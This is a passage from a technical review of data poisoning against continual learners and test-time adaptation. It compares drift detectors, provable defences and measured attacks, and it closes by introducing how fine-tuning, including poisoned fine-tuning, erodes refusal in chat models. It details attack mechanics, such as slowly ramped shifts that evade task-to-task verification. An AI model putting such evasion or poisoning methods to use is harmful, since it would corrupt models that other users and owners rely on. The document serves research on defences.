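where x̃ᵢ and ỹₖ are the rebuilt values. The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a line through the recent averages to find their trend. A statistical test then checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one. If it does not, the detector signals drift.

This network keeps training on the stream, so poisoned records could gradually make fake data look familiar. Korycki and Krawczyk add two protections. One limits how much records with extreme losses can affect each weight update. The other gives every input a noise model and a gate that can switch the input off if it looks corrupted. When they tested the protections separately, the limit helped more against scattered poisoned records, and the gates helped more against fake concepts.

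An experiment compared the new detector with five standard ones on 12 streams, pairing each with the same type of decision tree. The new detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, even when only 5% to 30% of records had labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, its classifier showed no sharp decline on any stream. Many of the classifiers paired with standard detectors approached random guessing, and under the heaviest concept-based attack they all did worse than guessing.

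The last result is surprisingly bad, given that the heaviest attack inserts only 25,000 fake records, about 2.5% of the shortest stream and 0.3% of the longest. For accuracy to fall below guessing, the classifiers must have kept failing on genuine records long after each fake concept ended. Korycki and Krawczyk say the fake records took over the updates, but they don't explain why training on the genuine records that followed didn't correct the classifiers.

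Their evidence is also classifier accuracy. They do not count how many alarms followed real drift and how many followed an attack. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) warns that higher accuracy does not show that a detector has found real drift. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to produce higher accuracy, up to a point, probably because the classifier then retrains more often on recent data. The new detector may well distinguish the two kinds of drift, but showing this would require an experiment that checks what each alarm followed.

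An alarm from a standard drift detector is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran the early drift detection method, which monitors the distance between a classifier's errors, on network traffic under poisoning. Only a very small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a stream is stable. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructed streams that drift without setting off common detectors. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attackers can also target drift detectors for malware, although larger alterations can make a file look more unusual and so more likely to reach a human reviewer.

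### A game between attacker and regulariser

Korycki and Krawczyk's evidence is entirely experimental. Hu and Duan, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, ask which attacks a learner can provably survive. They treat each task as a round of a zero-sum game. The attacker perturbs the task's data so that the new weights perform as badly as possible on all tasks so far. The defender tries to minimize the damage by choosing the matrix H, which sets how hard it is to change the weights in each direction.

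Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. T is the number of tasks, K is the number of tasks the attacker poisons, and M is the limit on the expected squared size of each perturbation.

- An attack is **frequent** if K grows in proportion to T, and **infrequent** if K stays below a fixed number however long the stream is.
- It is **unbounded** if M grows at least in proportion to T, and **bounded** if M grows more slowly.
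- It is **shifted** if the perturbation has a non-zero average, and **non-shifted** if it averages to zero, like noise.

A learner survives an attack, in their sense, if its excess risk goes to zero as the stream gets longer.

| Poisoned tasks | Size | Average of the perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | bounded | shifted | no guarantee possible |
| Frequent | unbounded | shifted or not | no guarantee possible |
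| Infrequent | unbounded | shifted or not | risk goes to zero with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | bounded | not shifted | risk goes to zero, faster with protection of sensitive directions |

A running average helps explain these results. Suppose the learner estimates a single number w* from one noisy measurement per task. If the regularisation strength grows in proportion to the number of tasks seen, the learner's estimate is the average of all measurements so far.

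An attacker who adds m to a tenth of the measurements moves the average by 0.1m, and this bias stays however long the stream runs. If the attacker adds m to only K measurements, the bias after T tasks is Km/T, which fades as T grows. With m = 5 and K = 10, it is 0.5 after 100 tasks and 0.005 after 10,000. If the attacker instead adds zero-mean noise of variance M to every measurement, the variance of the average increases by M/T. This increase vanishes as T grows if M is fixed, but not if M grows as fast as T.

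Hu and Duan's impossibility proof uses the same one-number problem and lets the regulariser vary freely. Each update is

wₜ = cₜ wₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ) × (measurement t),

where cₜ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for a stiffer regulariser. If the attacker adds Δ to every measurement, the expected error after T tasks is

Δ + (c₁c₂⋯c_T)(w₀ − w* − Δ).

Every sequence of regularisers fails in one of two ways. If the product of the c's goes to zero, the learner ends up wrong by Δ. Otherwise, the learner remains partly dependent on its arbitrary starting value w₀ and would fail even without an attack.

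The first outcome does not depend on regularisation. A stream in which the true value is w* and the attacker adds Δ is identical to an honest stream in which the true value is w* + Δ. Replay, or any other method that uses only the stream, would therefore fail in the same way.

The theorem shows only that, on some problems, no regularisation-based method can guarantee convergence, and in its proof the attacker poisons every task. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that no defence succeeds once an attacker shifts a fixed proportion of tasks. When the attacker reaches only a tenth of the tasks, other estimators can limit the damage. With normally distributed noise, the median of the measurements would be wrong by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, however large m is. But that error would not fade either, and computing the median requires a stored estimate from every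 task.

### Comparing each task with the one before

Hu and Duan show why rejecting any task that causes an unusually large update is an unreliable defence against infrequent attacks. Suppose each update moves the estimate halfway to the latest measurement, an earlier attack has left the estimate at 15, and the true value is 5. Two clean tasks move the estimate to 10 and then to 7.5. If the attacker raises the second measurement to 15, the second update moves the estimate from 10 to 12.5. The second update has a length of 2.5 in both cases, so its length does not reveal the attack. The clean first update is twice as long because it corrects the error left by the earlier attack.

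Task-to-task verification removes the influence of the earlier history. It combines the two latest updates into a score,

dₜ = ‖ D¹(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − D²(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂) ‖,

where the matrices D¹ and D² depend on the regularisers and on the Hessians of the two tasks' losses. Hu and Duan choose them so that wₜ₋₂ cancels out. In the one-number problem, the score is simply the gap between the two latest measurements, which the learner can work out from its updates without storing any data. An update of 2.5 that covers half the distance must come from a measurement 5 away from the previous estimate. The score is therefore 0 for the two clean tasks and 10 when the attacker alters the second.

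The defence then works as follows:

1. The learner trains on task t and computes dₜ.
2. It compares dₜ with a threshold. The practical version raises an alarm if dₜ exceeds a multiple of the average of recent scores.
3. After an alarm, it restores the weights and regulariser from before task t − 1. This discards two updates, because a large gap does not show which of the two tasks was poisoned.

For linear regression, Hu and Duan derive a threshold such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, no clean pair of tasks exceeds it. In the one-number problem the threshold is σ√(2T/ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With T = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is about 63σ, while the gap between two clean measurements is typically around 1.4σ. The threshold is this high because it must hold for any noise distribution. If the noise were normal, about 5σ would be enough. Hu and Duan also prove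 a tighter version for noise without heavy tails.

The threshold determines how much harm an undetected attack can do. Each undetected shift is at most of order σ√(T/ε). K of them move the average by K times that amount divided by T, which is Kσ/√(εT). The excess risk is a squared error, so it is of order

K² / (εT).

Doubling the number of poisoned tasks, K, can quadruple the damage, while making the stream length, T, ten times longer reduces the damage to a tenth. If K grows in proportion to T, the bound on the damage also grows and no longer provides any guarantee.

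To compute the exact score, the learner has to store 3p² + 2p numbers for a model with p weights, or about three trillion for a million weights. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces this to a multiple of p.

### Protecting the most sensitive directions

If the attacker poisons nearly every task, rejecting the poisoned ones would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan's other defence instead accepts all the data and changes the regulariser. It applies to bounded, non-shifted attacks, which behave like noise chosen to do the learner the most harm.

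Some directions in weight space are more sensitive to altered labels than others. When all tasks share the same main directions, the sensitivity of direction j is

γⱼ / ( n(λⱼ + γⱼ)² ),

where γⱼ measures how much the current data vary in that direction, λⱼ is the strength of the regulariser there and n is the number of examples. An attacker with a limited budget does most harm by spending all of it on the most sensitive direction.

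With one example and no regularisation, two directions with γ = 1 and γ = 0.1 have sensitivities of 1 and 10. The attacker therefore chooses the second, where the data constrain the weights only weakly and noise easily moves them. Raising λ for that direction to about 0.22 lowers its sensitivity to 1, so the attacker no longer gains by choosing it. This also slows learning in that direction, because each update now covers only about a third of the distance to the value that fits the task, instead of all of it.

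The full defence balances this drawback against the possible damage in every direction. The protected directions end up equally sensitive, and the others keep their usual regularisation. To calculate the defence, the defender needs an upper limit on the attacker's budget M. In the special case that Hu and Duan analyse, the risk falls in proportion to 1/T both with this regulariser and with an ordinary one similar to EWC, but this regulariser improves the constant, which no longer depends on the most sensitive direction.

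### A hundred tasks, ten of them poisoned

Hu and Duan tested both defences on image streams of 100 tasks, each with 500 images. For CIFAR-100, they trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen, pretrained vision transformer. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

In the test of infrequent shifted attacks, the attacker poisoned 10 randomly chosen tasks. The alarm threshold was 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. Task-to-task verification detected all the attacks on both streams. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner, while plain EWC and iCaRL improved more slowly. Accuracy during training showed little sign of the attacks, so an owner who watched only accuracy could have missed them.

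On CIFAR-100, however, the attacker added 10 to all 768 features of every image in a poisoned task. The clean tasks were random samples of the same images, so their average features must have been nearly equal. Simply comparing averages would probably have caught this attack too. The experiment shows that the score can detect large shifts, but not that a learner needs it to detect them.

The published algorithm and the description of the experiments also differ on the rollback. The algorithm discards two updates, but in the experiments the learner reportedly returned to the checkpoint before the current task, which discards only one. Discarding one update is enough if the alarm comes as soon as a poisoned task arrives, but if the alarm comes one task late, the poisoned update remains.

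iCaRL did better than plain EWC under these rare attacks. Its memory held clean images from earlier tasks, five per class for CIFAR-100, and training on them pulled the weights back. The ranking reversed when the attacker could add bounded, zero-mean noise to every CIFAR-100 task. iCaRL then did much worse than the regularisation-based methods, and protecting the sensitive directions did better than plain EWC.

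Hu and Duan attribute the reversal to iCaRL's lack of a penalty on weight changes, which leaves its sensitive directions exposed. Its memory may also contribute, because if the attacker alters every task, the stored examples are probably poisoned too, and replay trains the model on them again. Testing iCaRL with a guaranteed clean memory would separate these explanations. In either case, whether replay or regularisation is safer against poisoning depends on how many tasks the attacker can reach.

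### When the right answer really changes

The guarantee for task-to-task verification assumes that one set of true weights fits every task and that the attacker alters only labels. The true rule connecting inputs to labels therefore never changes, so any large difference between tasks must come from noise or an attack. The experiments did not test natural shift either, because all 100 tasks were random parts of one dataset. On CIFAR-100, the score detected an attack that altered features, which the guarantee does not cover.

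Hu and Duan's own formula shows what would happen under natural shift. Before they assume a shared solution, the quantity inside the score is approximately

E¹(w*ₜ − w*ₜ₋₁) + E²ηₜ₋₁ + E³ηₜ,

where w*ₜ is the best set of weights for task t, ηₜ is the attacker's perturbation and the E's are known matrices. The leading term is the genuine difference between the tasks. In the one-number problem, the score is the size of

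(true change) + ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁,

plus noise. A true value that jumps by 10 produces exactly the same score as an attacker who adds 10. The learner would then discard two genuine tasks, including the first evidence of the new situation.

Hu and Duan argue that the difference between tasks normally stays stable if engineers normalise each dataset. But normalisation only rescales the data. It cannot stop the demand for electricity at a given temperature from changing, or new classes from arriving. The practical threshold is a multiple of recent scores, so if every task brought a large change, the threshold would rise and let through poison of a similar size.

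The formula also shows that a patient attacker can avoid detection by raising the shift a little at a time, because perturbations of consecutive tasks partly cancel in the score. Suppose the attacker poisons ten tasks in a row, shifting them by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, where one unit is just below the threshold. Neighbouring tasks never differ by more than one unit, so there is no alarm, but the total shift is 30 units instead of the 10 that the argument behind the K² bound allows. The squared error is then nine times as large. For a fixed K, the damage still fades in proportion to 1/T, as in the published bound, but it starts from a higher level and grows faster with K than the bound allows. The proof misses this case because it limits each shift by its effect on the next score, without accounting for a second perturbation that hides that effect.

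### Identifying the type of change

Some monitors are designed to identify the type of change as well as its size. *What Changed?* (2026) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It notes that with detectors based on a classifier's errors, every alarm is interpreted as a change in that relation, while detectors based on inputs alone cannot detect such a change. Its monitor computes one statistic for each kind. A change in the relation calls for retraining, and a change in the inputs calls for reweighting or new data.

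This helps with natural shift, but it could make poisoning worse. An attacker who flips labels changes the relation between inputs and labels in the training data. A monitor could report this change correctly, and the recommended response would be to retrain on the new data, which is what the attacker wants.

LargeMonitor, the system that Yuan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, goes further and asks a large pretrained model to name the cause. It first passes each batch of images through a frozen vision network, so the features do not change as the learner trains. It then measures the similarity Cₜ between the new batch and a buffer of recent images, and adds up the evidence of a fall:

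Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − Cₜ) − κσ).

Here μ is the recent median similarity, σ measures its usual spread and κ sets how much variation to ignore. An alarm is raised when Sₜ exceeds a set multiple of σ. Suppose μ is 0.80, σ is 0.02, κ is 0.5 and the alarm level is 8σ, or 0.16. If similarity drops to 0.74, each batch adds 0.05 to Sₜ and the fourth triggers the alarm. If similarity declines so slowly that the median stays within 0.01 of it, Sₜ remains at zero. The test can therefore miss both slow natural drift and an attack that imitates it.

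After an alarm, a model that handles both images and text compares old and new images and assigns the alarm to one of four categories: new class, domain shift, corruption, and noise or false alarm. The learner does the most extra training for a new class, about half as much for a domain shift, and still less for corruption, when it also skips half of the updates to its replay memory.

In the published tests, the smallest of four vision networks detected abrupt changes of class without errors on several streams. But on a stream of objects filmed in changing surroundings, only the largest network, with 6.7 billion parameters, detected every change without delay.

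There is much less evidence for diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues say they measure diagnosis accuracy, but they give one example and no accuracy number. They also report how LargeMonitor affects MVP-R, a continual-learning method with a replay memory. The table shows percentage accuracy with 2,000 stored images. In the blurry streams, classes overlap between tasks, and LargeMonitor supplied only the times of the changes.

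| Stream | Information supplied | Average during the stream | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry CIFAR-100 | time of change | 78.2 → 80.0 | 84.1 → 84.2 |
| Blurry Tiny-ImageNet | time of change | 80.9 → 81.5 | 76.5 → 76.5 |
| Blurry ImageNet-R | time of change | 48.1 → 51.9 | 47.3 → 49.3 |
| Mixed stream with three types of shift | time and type | 80.5 → 82.1 | 82.1 → 82.2 |

On the mixed stream, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which is within the range of gains from timing alone. The final gain of 0.2 points is no larger than the variation between runs. To show that the type of shift matters, the experiment would need a version that knows when each change happens but always responds the same way, and the results table has none. The paper also labels the version with shift-specific responses "oracle", which usually means a method received the correct answers, although it says elsewhere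 that the diagnoses came from LargeMonitor.

None of the streams contained an adversarial shift, and an attack is not among the possible diagnoses. The detector also uses only images, so it would not raise an alarm if an attacker flipped the labels of ordinary images, because the features would stay the same. Poisoned data that resembled a new class would trigger the strongest training response.

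### Evidence from outside the stream

Few researchers have tested a detector on both kinds of shift. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) observes that earlier work in its field studied drift and evasion only separately. Among detectors for continual learners, the one by Pawlak and colleagues has come closest to being tested on both. Each clean task contained ten classes from CIFAR-100, and the poisoned tasks contained corrupted images. The detector had to accept new classes and reject the poison, which it did fairly well. But a broken camera could have produced the same images, and presumably the same alarms. The test therefore shows that a detector can separate new classes from damaged images, but not that it can tell deliberate damage from accidental damage.

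Some decisions do not depend on whether a change is malicious. A learner should usually reject badly blurred training images whoever blurred them, unless it will have to classify blurred images after training. Intention matters when the new data are plausible, as when the same inputs begin to arrive with different labels. The owner then has to find out whether the new labels are true, but the impossibility argument shows that a consistent attacker can make it impossible to tell from the stream alone.

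Recent trusted samples can distinguish an attack from a genuine change. In the running-average example, an attacker who shifts a tenth of the measurements by 5 causes a lasting bias of 0.5. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the owner collects 100 new measurements that the attacker cannot alter. Their average has a standard error of 0.1, so a bias of 0.5 is easy to detect. If the true value had changed instead, the trusted average would have shifted along with the running average.

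An old trusted sample cannot distinguish an attack from a genuine change, because both make new data differ from it. The early task that sets the alarm threshold in Pawlak and colleagues' detector has the same limit. It shows how much a clean update normally changes the network, but not whether a later change is genuine. Fresh trusted labels cost money, and the attacks that waste labelling effort use up the budget for them. Randomly choosing some of the records to check would limit the waste, because the attacker could not steer that part of the budget towards fake records.

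Records of where the data came from provide a different kind of evidence. If only one of several independent suppliers reports a change that should affect them all, the owner has reason to hold back and check that supplier's data. If all of them report it, an attacker would need to control every supplier or something they share. Such records are less useful for local changes. A new disease may appear first in one hospital's data, and a rule that waits for other hospitals to report it would delay learning about it.

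## Adapting to unlabelled data after deployment

A deployed model rarely receives trusted labels, so its owner must either keep it fixed or use test-time adaptation, which updates the model using its own predictions. During adaptation, the model usually sees each batch only once and has no replay memory. It risks forgetting what it learned before deployment.

### One update

Many methods change only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside an image network. For a feature with value u, such a layer outputs

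γ(u − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β,

where μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, c is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned weights. Normally μ and σ² come from the training data. Fog or noise changes the typical feature values, so the stored statistics no longer fit.

Tent, an early method on which many later ones build, processes a batch in three steps:

1. It calculates μ and σ² from the batch itself and predicts the probability p_c of each class c for every image.
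2. It calculates the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p_c log p_c, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.
3. It takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy. The new values apply from the next batch.

Entropy does not depend on the correct label. Suppose a model that classifies images as cats or dogs gives a foggy picture of a cat a 60% probability of being a dog. Lowering the entropy raises the dog score relative to the cat score, with strength p(1 − p)·log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "dog". The strength doubles from 0.10 at 60% to 0.20 at 90%, then fades near certainty, but the push never reverses. All images share γ and β, so the same step can also move other cats towards "dog". A model that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Researchers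 call this collapse, and also use the term when a model stops predicting some of the classes.

CoTTA, introduced in 2022, trains a student network to match a teacher's predictions instead of minimizing entropy. The two networks start as identical copies. After each step, each teacher weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the corresponding student weight. CoTTA also resets about 1% of the student's weights, chosen at random, to their original values at each step. The teacher's slow updates delay the effect of a bad batch, but the student still learns the teacher's errors.

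### Gains over a frozen model

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* collects results on the standard corruption streams and on driving scenes that cycle through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for driving scenes, where the score measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. RMT is a teacher-student method with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

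| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.5 | 53.5 | 18.0 | 56.7 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 79.6 | 64.2 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 79.3 | 65.8 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 83.8 | 69.5 | 43.8 | 59.3 |
| RMT | 86.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 | 60.3 |

On the corruption streams, replacing only the batch statistics achieves 62% to 78% of RMT's gain without training any weights. On the driving scenes, this method and Tent both do worse than the frozen model. The survey attributes this to the different kind of normalisation in the network used there, which has no batch statistics to replace.

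Tent's gain on CIFAR-100-C is also less certain than it appears in the table. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 39.8% accuracy for Tent on an unattacked stream, 14 points below the study's frozen model. The survey takes its figures from several publications, so the settings may differ.

### Failures without an opponent

Errors build up over longer streams. According to the survey, running Tent through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions ten times without a reset can push its accuracy below 50%, which is worse than not adapting. The survey describes CoTTA and RoTTA as stable over repeated rounds. RoTTA keeps a class-balanced memory of recent inputs.

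That stability did not last in a harder test. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* uses streams in which ImageNet corruptions blend into one another over about 110,000 batches. On the easiest streams, the frozen model scored 33.9%, CoTTA 17.5% and RoTTA 2.3%. With a vision transformer, CMF, which keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones, beat the frozen model on the easiest streams (61.5% to 54.9%) but fell far below it on the hardest (1.8% to 14.8%). In one run of another method, the model stopped predicting any of ten monitored classes, although those classes appeared as often as before.

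Streams in which one class dominates for a while create a different problem. Suppose a feature averages 3 for cars and 0 for everything else. In a batch with 10% cars, the mean is 0.3, so a typical car is 2.7 above it. In a batch of only cars, the mean is 3, so a typical car no longer stands out. A motorway camera can easily produce such batches. Moderate imbalance is not always serious, however. In an ImageNet-C test from the same paper on resets, class-imbalanced batches changed every method's accuracy by less than one point.

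### Poisoned inputs and their place in the stream

An attacker can exploit the updates by submitting inputs that make the model worse for other users. Cong, He and colleagues tested this on four early methods, including Tent, in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023). Their attacker knows the adaptation method and has images similar to the training data, but cannot see the model's weights or outputs. By default, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 32/255, which is a large change.

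In the most striking result, ten poisoned images cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. The model used DUA, which keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics and gives the first new images a weight of nearly 10% each. With the published settings, ten images replace about 55% of the average. The poisoned images used against DUA were ordinary images with random noise added, so a faulty camera could do similar damage.

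DUA's accuracy depended heavily on the order of the inputs. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the frozen model scored 58.1%. When 500 poisoned images came first and 500 unpoisoned blurred ones followed, DUA ended at 66.2%, about its normal level. In the reverse order, it ended at 44.4%. Later images overwrite the effect of earlier ones on the running average, whether or not the earlier ones were poisoned. However, undoing the damage can take more images than causing it. After 20 poisoned images, 100 unpoisoned ones brought accuracy back only to 64.5%.

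Unpoisoned data helped less when it came before the poisoned data than when it came after. Test-time training, which updates much more of the network than the other three methods, gained 8.5 points from 5,000 unpoisoned images and then lost 22.6 points after 100 poisoned ones. All four methods recovered when enough unpoisoned data followed, but Cong and colleagues did not settle whether poisoning can do permanent damage.

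### Attackers who share the service with other users

Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by giving attackers too much access. Their attacker knows the original weights, as anyone would for a public model, and keeps a private copy up to date by training it on the outputs the deployed model returns to the attacker. The attacker cannot see other users' inputs or submit all the poison before adaptation starts. The table shows accuracy on other users' inputs, which have natural corruptions but no poison, first without an attack and then under the most harmful attack tested.

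| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.2 | 53.8 | 17.9 |
| Tent | 80.3 → 26.1 | 39.8 → 7.9 | 36.5 → 22.0 |
| EATA | 82.0 → 54.8 | 67.8 → 52.7 | – |
| SAR | 81.1 → 73.2 | 68.4 → 43.9 | 38.7 → 27.4 |
| CoTTA | 83.5 → 81.7 | 67.9 → 67.2 | 37.0 → 31.2 |
| ROID | 83.6 → 80.9 | 70.9 → 67.7 | 46.6 → 40.1 |

EATA skips uncertain inputs and penalises changes to important weights. SAR looks for weights where small changes have little effect on prediction entropy. ROID mixes the original model's weights back in after every update. CoTTA and ROID lost little accuracy on the CIFAR streams. On ImageNet-C, every attacked method was still more accurate than the frozen model.

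### Reusing the model's own mistakes

*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker repeatedly submits unaltered images of one class that the model has already misclassified. The attacker needs some labelled images and the model's predicted labels, but no knowledge of its weights, its adaptation method or other users' inputs. Hoang and colleagues call this the first black-box attack on test-time adaptation and classify Cong and colleagues' attack as white-box. Cong's attacker also had no access to the weights, but needed to know the adaptation method and have data similar to the training set.

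The attack works because many methods train on randomly altered copies of each input. When the model misclassifies an image, it learns the wrong label for all the copies spread around that image. This moves the class boundary into the victim class and produces more mistakes for the attacker to reuse.

Hoang and colleagues attacked seven methods: CoTTA, EATA, RMT, RoTTA, ROID, TRIBE and PeTTA. Averaged over 500 updates, accuracy fell by 3 to 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 1 to 21 on CIFAR-100-C and 0 to 7 on ImageNet-C. The paper also reports larger percentages, which are relative increases in error. All seven attacked methods did worse than the frozen model on CIFAR-100-C, but none did on CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA lost the least accuracy on both CIFAR streams, but on CIFAR-100-C it was 3 points less accurate than the frozen model even without an attack.

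### How much of the damage needs an opponent

Most adaptation methods assume that inputs arrive as independent random samples. An attacker who reuses the model's mistakes breaks this assumption deliberately, but natural streams can break it too. A fixed camera may film the same misread road sign for hours, and the model will train on its mistake in every frame.

Hoang and colleagues point out that ordinary users could cause the same failure by accident, but their main experiments do not measure how often this would happen. They compare the attack with a normal stream, but the attack both concentrates on one class and selects images the model misclassifies. Testing a stream of randomly chosen images from the victim class would separate the two effects. If that stream did nearly as much harm as the attack, a long run of one class would be dangerous even without selecting misclassified images.

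Su and colleagues' figures for Tent can be used to separate, roughly, the accuracy it loses on its own from the accuracy it loses to an attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent lost 14 points relative to the frozen model without an attack and another 32 under the worst attack, so about 30% of the total loss occurred without an attacker. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent gained 24 points without an attack, so the whole loss was due to the attacker. One attack raised Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 39.8% to 66.1%, perhaps because the poisoned images interrupted the decline that occurs without an attack.

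Cong and colleagues found that poisoned inputs consistently lowered the accuracy of models that adapt after deployment, and by more than natural corruptions did. When the models adapted to one natural corruption and were tested on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

### Statistics, filters and several views

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) compares several defences, including its own, SAFER. SAFER makes four altered copies of each image and smooths each copy with a blur, a frequency filter or a similar step. It compares the network's features for the original and the copies, drops the version that agrees least with the rest, and averages the remaining predictions. The underlying method then adapts to that average.

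The tests use three image collections in which the model must handle a new visual style or source. The table shows accuracy with no attack and with every input attacked, averaged over four test domains per collection. Unlike the poisoning studies, this one measures accuracy on the attacked images.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 80.1 → 37.6 | 75.3 → 21.5 | 62.6 → 7.3 |
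| Frozen model with adversarial training | 58.1 → 57.8 | 51.9 → 51.8 | 38.0 → 37.9 |
| Tent | 85.3 → 27.8 | 72.2 → 25.1 | 63.2 → 9.5 |
| EATA | 82.8 → 27.5 | 68.7 → 26.1 | 62.0 → 11.1 |
| Tent with median statistics | 83.8 → 25.0 | 70.8 → 25.5 | 60.6 → 10.9 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.5 → 79.5 | 69.4 → 62.1 | 59.5 → 51.7 |

Median statistics replace the batch mean with a median, so that a few malicious inputs have less influence. They barely helped here, but the test was unfair because every input was malicious, and a median offers no protection in that case.

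SAFER did far better under attack, but it lost about one to four points of accuracy without an attack and needed roughly five times the computation. Much of the benefit comes from smoothing the images. Plain JPEG compression raised Tent's accuracy under attack on PACS from 27.8% to 75.8%. The attacker prepared the perturbations in advance on another model. When Koziak and Guo instead used an attack that accounted for SAFER's random alterations, the defence collapsed.

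To test defences against harm to other users, Su and colleagues added protections one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. Skipping uncertain inputs raised accuracy from 26.1% to 64.1% under an attack that produced uncertain predictions, but only from 45.9% to 53.8% under an attack that produced confident mistakes. Adding altered copies of the inputs raised accuracy to 80.0% and 76.0% respectively, and adding a slowly updated teacher model brought both to about 80%. CoTTA, which also uses altered copies and a slowly updated teacher, scored 83.5% without an attack, so these protections need not greatly reduce accuracy under natural shift.

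Altered copies have the opposite effect when the attacker reuses mistakes. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, stronger alterations made the damage worse, and losses that did not use altered copies held up better. An owner who adds altered copies to resist perturbed inputs may therefore make this attack easier.

### Resets and anchors

Resetting the model to its original weights removes accumulated errors, but also everything useful it has learned since deployment. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* proposes resetting only when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than the running average. The method resets the layers nearest the output, and resets more layers the further the concentration exceeds that average. A penalty similar to EWC then pulls important weights back towards their earlier adapted values.

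On the hardest natural streams, this raised ROID's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for full resets on a fixed schedule and 1.3% for the frozen model. On the easiest natural streams, it added only 1.5 points. The closest evidence on poisoning comes from Su and colleagues' experiments, where randomly restoring weights alone raised accuracy from 45.9% to 70.3% under confident poison and from 26.1% to 49.3% under uncertain poison. An attacker might also trigger resets by submitting batches of a single class, which could keep the model from adapting to a real change.

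Anchoring continuously keeps the model near its original state. ROID's weight mixing worked well against Su and colleagues' poison, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell from 71.2% to 52.7% when the attacker reused the model's mistakes. Hoang and colleagues also tried replaying the original training data, keeping features close to those of the original classes, and mixing in the original weights, each of which reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

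### When to keep the model frozen

A frozen model is the better choice when adaptation gains little even without an attack. On unattacked VLCS images, the frozen model beat Tent by 3 points and Tent with SAFER by 6. A frozen model is also safer if the network lacks the layers that the adaptation method updates, or if the model must run unmonitored for a long time.

If adaptation does help in normal conditions, the choice depends on how often attacks occur. Let f be the frozen model's accuracy, a the adapted model's accuracy without an attack and b its accuracy under attack. If b is lower than f, adaptation has the higher average accuracy as long as the share of time under attack is below

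(a − f)/(a − b).

For ROID on CIFAR-100-C, with an attacker who reuses mistakes, f is 60.6%, a is 71.2% and b is 52.7%, which gives a limit of about 57%. This is optimistic because it assumes the damage ends with the attack, whereas a collapsed model may stay collapsed until someone resets it. The average also hides how badly the model does on the class the attacker chose, so an owner who cannot accept failure on that class should freeze the model at a much lower risk of attack.

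The owner can run a frozen copy alongside the adapted model and compare the two on a small labelled sample. With 400 labelled inputs, the standard error of the difference is at most five percentage points, so the comparison can reveal a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. Freezing the model prevents one user's inputs from changing other users' answers, but it does not make those answers robust. On OfficeHome, the frozen model classified 7.3% of the attacked images correctly.

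## Safety of language models fine-tuned in sequence

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then fine-tune those models on their own data. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even when the data contain nothing harmful. In continual-learning terms, safety training is the first task and each later round of fine-tuning is another. The shift is natural when the customer's data are harmless, and adversarial when someone poisons the data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Researchers can therefore compare both kinds of shift on the same model with the same measure.

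### Attack success rate

For a set H of harmful requests, the attack success rate is

ASR = (number of requests in H that the model answers harmfully) / |H|.

The name is a little misleading here, because the requests are usually plain questions with no trick to bypass the model's refusal. A second language model usually judges the answers. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching the answers for stock refusal phrases misses some refusals, because fine-tuned models word them differently.

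Studies use different requests and judges, so their rates of compliance with harmful requests are not directly comparable. Because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero, some studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refuses.

### Harmless and poisoned data on one model

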